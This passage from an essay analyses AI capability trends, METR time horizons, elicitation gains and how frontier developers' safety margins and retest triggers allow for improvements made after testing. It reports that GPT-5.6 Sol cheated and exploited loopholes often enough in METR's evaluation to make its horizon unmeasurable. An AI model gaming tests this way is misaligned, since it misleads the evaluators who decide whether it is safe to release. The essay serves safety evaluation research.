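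Conventional post-training can also produce a sizeable gain. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, and the new version scored 137.1. That is four points above the original and less than three below the first R1. The Gemini pair shows almost no gain, although the intervals are wide. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't guarantee a six-point step, and the o1 steps may combine several changes.

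### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, give a second long record.

A simple model shows how the measure behaves. Suppose that a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of λ per hour of human work. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is e^(−λt), and the horizon is

h = ln 2 / λ

Halving the rate of mistakes doubles the horizon, so a steady proportional fall in mistakes gives a straight line when the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Researchers summarise this trend as a doubling time. The pass rate on tasks of one fixed length would instead stay near zero and then rise sharply, as pⁿ does.

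Epoch AI reproduces an older set of METR's estimates, which ends in November 2025. Straight-line fits to the record horizons in that set give these approximate doubling times:

| Records since | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 190 days |
| 2023 | 170 days |
| 2024 | 140 days |

The doubling time is shorter for later starting years, so this record also accelerates. METR has since moved to a revised set of tasks, and its current figures differ from these. Estimates of when the acceleration began differ. Epoch AI dates a 40% speed-up to October 2024, just after the release of o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an essay on LessWrong, dates the change to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in chain of thought are already on the faster trend.

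The large steps on the index barely appear in METR's record. o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes, 19% longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 19 minutes. When Epoch AI launched the index, it gave a rule of thumb that five points roughly correspond to one doubling of the horizon, so a gain of 5.8 points should have more than doubled it. Six weeks later, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI classes as a non-reasoning model, took the lead with 30 minutes. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the largest proportional rise between consecutive records since GPT-4, more than doubling the previous best.

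One explanation is that early reasoning training helped most with self-contained questions, which make up much of the index, and less with long programming tasks that require an agent to act. METR's estimates are also very uncertain, and its intervals for the two models, 9 to 34 minutes and 12 to 41 minutes, largely overlap. Later estimates are no more precise. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "on-trend" with a horizon of 162 minutes, but the interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes. With intervals this wide, a real twofold jump in a single model could easily go unnoticed.

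Epoch AI includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks, so METR's record and the index are not independent either, and agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Lower bounds and a disputed score

METR treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds, because better elicitation can make a very large difference. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did lighter elicitation for the rest. If METR underestimated every model's horizon by the same factor, the trend line would be too low but its slope would be right. Uneven effort is a worse problem, because a model with a well-tuned scaffold can look like a step in the trend. METR later found no significant gain from using Claude Code and Codex instead of its own scaffolds, which makes a large error of this kind less likely for the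 models in that comparison.

The scoring of rule-breaking has turned out to matter much more. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. The magazine R&D World gives the results under three rules:

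| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR's tasks take people up to about a day, and the highest figure is far beyond the range in which they give reliable results.

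The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 140 days, that is about 21 months of progress, and the gap depends entirely on what the testers count as success. Under the usual rule, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, but under the most generous rule it would be the largest jump in the record. There is no such jump in the index, where Sol scores 161.1, which is 2.4 points above GPT-5.5 and slightly below the record that GPT-5.5 Pro had already set.

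### Mixed levels of elicitation in the published record

A trend can also mislead when some models are tested with better elicitation than others. Starace describes how Pimpale and colleagues (2025) forecast the abilities of AI agents separately for low and high elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. A forecaster who used weak scaffolds for older models and a strong one for this model would see a 29-point gain that came from the scaffold rather than the model.

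Keeping elicitation consistent avoids this, but the forecast still depends on the level chosen. The low-elicitation series reaches any given score later. If scaffolds help stronger models less, as some of the controlled comparisons suggest, that series will also rise faster as it catches up, and extrapolating it will overestimate future growth. A gap measured for one model on one benchmark isn't enough to estimate the size of this error.

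Starace also reports an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper's test conditions were 10.85 ECI points behind the frontier at the time of the evaluation. This is about nine months of progress at 14 points a year, and almost as large as the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1.

Gringras and Salahshoor call this distance a "publication elicitation gap", but it covers more than elicitation in the usual sense. A paper can fall behind because the researchers tested an older or cheaper model, even if they got the best possible performance from it. The audit does show why the research literature is a poor source for dating a jump. Papers may still report results from before a step several months after it happened, and a year of gains may then appear at once when researchers switch to newer models.

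### Software progress as a whole

Some researchers try to capture all improvements except extra compute in one number, called software progress. It is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Better algorithms, data and post-training all count towards it, so in principle it includes much of what elicitation adds.

Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, a newsletter of informal analysis, reviews the estimates. For pretraining, they range from 1.1 to 300 times less compute per year. The author's best guess, including post-training, is 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely publish their training compute and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to measure a trend.

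These figures do little to explain the steps of late 2024, because no published estimate fully captures post-training. There is too little public data on post-training compute to work out its trend. One common method also assumes that software is equally good at every company and improves at a constant exponential rate, which would spread any sudden gain over several years. Parker Whitfill argued that assuming equal quality could bias the estimates, and that true growth could be up to nine times slower than one of them implies.

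The author doubts that better algorithms alone could explain such fast progress. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would need about a million times less compute than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, to reach the same capability. The two designs don't differ enough to make that plausible. The author attributes much of the improvement to better training data, including text that other models wrote, and some to algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. The author also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

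Software progress of 10 times a year could come from either sudden or gradual gains. Chain-of-thought prompting has an estimated gain of about 9 times on school mathematics, which would equal eleven months of progress at that rate if it held for capability in general. A long series of improvements of a few percent each could add up to the same amount, and the annual average would be the same in both cases.

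## Safety evaluations when ability can rise after the test

AI companies also use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. They measure dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems, and compare the results with a threshold. A model above the threshold needs more than the ordinary safeguards before release. That decision stands for months, while users keep finding better prompts, tools and scaffolds for the same weights.

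CORE-Bench doesn't test for dangerous abilities, but its scores show how a safety evaluation could wrongly clear a model. If the danger threshold had been 50%, testers would have cleared Claude Opus 4.5 after it scored 42% in CORE-Agent. With the same weights, the model scored 78% in Claude Code.

How a developer can respond to a gain after the test depends on how people access the model. If they use it through the developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can do neither, so the original test has to allow for every later improvement, not only those found before the next test.

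### How a safety margin works

The usual answer is a safety margin, an allowance for gains that might come before the next test. If T is the danger threshold, S is the measured score and G is the largest gain the developer expects before testing again, the model counts as safe when

S + G < T

The numbers in this example are invented. Experts judge that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of simulated attacks. The developer tests every six months and sets G at 12 points, so a score of 38% or more calls for stronger safeguards. A new model scores 30%, and the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards.

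The developer chose 12 points from experience. Over the previous six months, better scaffolds had halved an older model's error rate per step, and its score had risen by 10 points, from 1% to 11%. But suppose that each attack takes 20 independent steps and fails if any step fails. The same improvement then adds far more to the score of a stronger model:

| Score at release | Success per step | Score after errors per step halve | Gain |
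|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.794 | 11% | 10 points |
| 12% | 0.900 | 36% | 24 points |
| 24% | 0.932 | 50% | 26 points |
| 30% | 0.942 | 55% | 25 points |

The new model crosses the danger threshold with no change to its weights. To allow for errors being halved, the developer should have called for stronger safeguards at 24%, not 38%. An allowance defined as a cut in errors per step would have worked for both the old model and the new one, but the allowance in percentage points worked only for the old one.

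Partial credit would make this jump look smaller, but an attack that fails at the nineteenth step may do no damage, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters here.

### Attempts to size the allowance

METR, formerly ARC Evals, recommends a safety margin in its example evaluation protocol to cover gains made after the test. The developer may keep improving the model before the next round of tests, and malicious or reckless outsiders may improve it themselves, particularly if they have stolen the weights. In METR's 2024 experiment on GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training improved performance far more than METR's own scaffolds did, which suggests that the right margin depends heavily on what the developer has done before the test. A raw base model needs a much wider margin than one that already has competent post-training for agent work.

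According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's earlier testing method included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a model and the next capability threshold. The buffer was a multiple of scale, so we can compare it with compute-equivalent gains. Epoch AI's typical range for a single post-training technique is 5 to 30 times the training compute, so one new technique could use up the whole buffer. Techniques that testers use in the test don't count against it.

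In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best). It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. It also admitted that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict buffers with confidence.

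Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Like the metric-artifact explanation, this assumption is about the next, larger model, and it is little help in predicting how much a better scaffold will improve the current one.

The company replaced the fixed numbers with general requirements to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. It said that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to set a precise buffer. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had led to rushed elicitation. A longer interval should make each test better, but it also gives outsiders more time to find improvements,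 so the allowance for those improvements has to grow too.

Under a later version of its policy, from 2025, Anthropic could keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a safety margin with no number attached. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current version has no such rule.

Two researchers, Eli and Joel, tried to forecast the allowance directly as part of risk-assessment work for SaferAI. They offered their write-up on gains from post-training enhancements as a possible input to company safety policies and as background for their planned experiments. They published it early to get feedback, and warn that it contains a lot of guesswork, some of it poorly justified, and untidy conceptual choices. It is therefore a starting point for research, and a developer could not base a release decision on it.

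Any such forecast has to estimate how many new techniques will appear before the next test, how much each will add, and how much their gains will overlap. If the gains from elicitation techniques overlap as much as those from the pretraining changes that Gundlach and colleagues combined, multiplying them together will make the margin too wide.

The speed of improvement is harder to allow for. A commenter on Eli and Joel's post points out that post-training methods are quick to try because they don't require waiting for a new large model. The commenter also cites early systems that improve their own scaffolds, and says that their gains level off but are larger with better underlying models. The scaffolds that GPT-5.5 and other models built for GPT-5.4-mini in 2026 support this concern. If models shorten the time it takes to find a good scaffold, an allowance based on the past six months will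 be too small for the next six.

### How developers promise to elicit during testing

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation, meaning testing that does not underestimate what a model can do, as a common part of company safety policies. Companies differ a good deal in how much they promise in their current policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most specific policy. OpenAI aims to approximate everything its assumed adversary could get out of a model. It tests a version that almost never refuses the test questions, using the highest-capability settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. If it plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model, since an attacker could do that. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people might later achieve.

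Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on a similar idea. The company tries to test each model with suitable scaffolding, inference compute and other additions, so that it assesses the systems people are likely to build with the model as well as the model alone. It then sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The invented example uses the same calculation, but the framework describes the safety buffer without giving its size.

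Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, is the least specific about elicitation. The company promises to put significant effort into investigating the case that a model is risky, for example through capability evaluations. But apart from the changelog, the policy doesn't mention elicitation techniques or a numerical buffer. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies on regular Risk Reports, in which it has to describe its evaluations and defend its conclusions. Its testers may well elicit as thoroughly as OpenAI's, but outsiders can't check this against a written standard.

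The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, at the level that realistic misusers could reach. The code is voluntary, but CSET calls it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the legal duties behind the code have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

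### What triggers a new test

A later jump in capability will go unnoticed unless something prompts another test, however thorough the first one was. The table compares what each company has committed to do after four kinds of event.

| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New leading model | Risk analysis at release if it is significantly more capable than models already analysed | Automated evaluations before release | Full assessment before first external release |
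| More post-training of an existing model | Risk analysis under the same condition | Evaluations if ability rises unexpectedly and significantly | Check for material changes in ability, then a full assessment if they could undermine the safety case |
| Better scaffold from outside the company | Next regular Risk Report | Reassessment as needed | Monitoring after release |
| Passage of time | Risk Report every three to six months | Six-monthly check on whether a model's report needs an update | More frequent tests if progress outpaces the safety buffer |

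All three companies have firm rules for new models and new versions of old ones, but they are vaguer about gains that occur without a change to the weights. OpenAI comes closest to a rule, promising to watch for changes in elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations when necessary. It also retests after a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing users to fine-tune it, adding major features or releasing its weights. But a scaffold that an outsider publishes online doesn't change OpenAI's own offering, so someone at the company has to notice it and decide that it matters.

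Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover every publicly available model, whether or not anyone has noticed a rise in its ability. But a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later. If someone finds a much better scaffold the day after a report's coverage date, about seven months could pass before Anthropic has to account for it in a Risk Report.

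The six-monthly check on OpenAI's most capable models comes from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document in which the company explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI doesn't have to update a model's report if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. To use the first exception properly, OpenAI has to know that nobody has found a way to get more out of the model, which it can learn only by looking for one. Lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points could do this, but OpenAI says only that it may run them.

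Those evaluations correspond to part of the EU code. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the sequence as lighter evaluations at appropriate trigger points, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. OpenAI says it will update a model's report when it has reason to believe the original safety justification no longer holds, and its examples include further post-training and new integrations with its own systems. Connecting a model to Codex could therefore count, but it is less clear whether a better scaffold from a third party would.

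These texts may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was revising its April 2025 Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

### Thresholds counted in training compute

Legislators need a simple way to decide which models a law covers, and they have mostly chosen training compute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

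Better prompts and scaffolds don't count toward either threshold, because they use no training compute. A model trained with 2×10²⁴ FLOP, for example, is at a fifth of the EU threshold. If chain-of-thought prompting improves performance as much as nine times the training compute would, as Davidson and colleagues estimated for school mathematics, this model would do as well on those problems as one trained with 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP and used without such prompting. It would then match a model above the EU threshold while remaining far below the threshold itself. Extra inference compute also improves performance without counting toward either threshold.

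Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning adds to a model's training compute, but often too little to matter for a compute threshold. If a model started at 9×10²⁴ FLOP and its reinforcement learning run used the same share of pretraining compute as R1-Zero's (3.75%), it would end at about 9.3×10²⁴, still under the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The change becomes hard to miss only when developers use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, as xAI's chart suggests for Grok 4, because the total then roughly doubles.

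These laws use compute to select models for closer attention, not to determine when their abilities jump, and most leading models are probably above the EU threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below it. The weakness matters more for smaller models, which may gain a lot from elicitation and never come under the rules.

Anthropic's former policy had a better version of the same idea. From October 2024 it called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Effective compute includes better algorithms as well as more hardware. In the current policy's example, three times as much compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold effective increase. Such a measure could in principle include the gain from a scaffold, but someone would have to run the tests to find out how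 much effective compute the scaffold was worth, so the measure couldn't be used to decide when to run them. The six-month limit didn't have this problem.

OpenAI keeps its legal framework separate from its Preparedness Framework for a similar reason. The legal framework uses the compute thresholds in the law, but the Preparedness Framework can cover any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, whether or not it meets those compute thresholds.

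### Cyber and biology

The controlled comparisons of scaffolds mostly used programming, web research and games, so their results may not apply to dangerous abilities. METR's 2024 tasks have the same limitation, since only two of the 195 were hacking puzzles, and those made up 2% of the total score. METR thought that dangerous abilities might have more room for easy gains, because they are further from the tasks OpenAI had already optimised the model for.

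This is probably less true of cyber abilities now, since breaking into software takes many of the same skills as repairing it, and developers train heavily on programming. Biology may be different, because developers have little commercial reason to train a model on the steps of making a weapon. An adversary who did so might see larger gains.

Some danger thresholds already include tools. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, its highest, refers to a tool-augmented model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Its Critical level for biology includes a model that can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat once connected to tools and equipment. Without laboratory equipment, such a model could not meet this second condition, however much it knew. Connecting the equipment could take it from no ability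 to complete the process to a dangerous level of ability in one step. This is like the missing-step example from the mathematics, so the metric-artifact explanation is no reason for reassurance.

Information tools can also help. Another reader of Eli and Joel's post describes an assistant that queries AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, and adds the results to its context before it answers. The combination would be more powerful and easier to use than either system alone. Testing either one by itself would miss this.

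OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra changed in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold when given the right tools and access. OpenAI attributes the change to more evidence and additional evaluations. That is consistent with better testing of the same model, but OpenAI may also have trained the model further between the two dates, so Astra is not a clear case of late elicitation.

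The first announcement is also an example of a margin. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes such decisions as a precaution and says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A developer that follows this rule doesn't need to forecast the size of future gains exactly, but it still has to decide how much doubt is enough to treat a model as over the threshold.

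### When later jumps should be small

There is a good case that thorough testing makes most of this worry unnecessary. If developers use the best scaffolds before release, later users have less to discover. METR's scaffolds added only 8 points to a version of GPT-4 that already had competent post-training. Liu and Han found little difference on average between coding scaffolds, and strong models often need less help from scaffolds.

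If every task has 20 steps, a rise from 30% to 38%, the same as METR's, means cutting errors per step by about a fifth. If the developer in the invented example could be sure that no later improvement would cut errors by more than that, it could wait until a model scored 42% before adding stronger safeguards, rather than adding them at 24% to allow for a halving of errors.

The argument is strongest when the developer is also the model's most determined user. Google DeepMind accepts that others may put much more effort into eliciting abilities than it puts into assessing risk, and says evaluations should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up that research with its models, so it uses its own progress as evidence of what they can do there.

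The argument is weaker for outside testers. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 36 points higher at maximum effort with OpenAI's own memory features than in the Standard harness. OpenAI had those features all along, so the higher score would not have surprised it if it had tested with them. A regulator or independent laboratory that used only a generic scaffold could have badly underestimated the model.

The argument is weakest when the weights are public. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 a month before it released DeepSeek-R1, which was trained from the same base model and scored about 40 points higher on the AIME. Many other organisations could have afforded a reinforcement learning run like the one behind R1-Zero. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that such training worked but had not published its method. A tester who had tried every publicly documented elicitation technique on V3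 could still have missed the gain.
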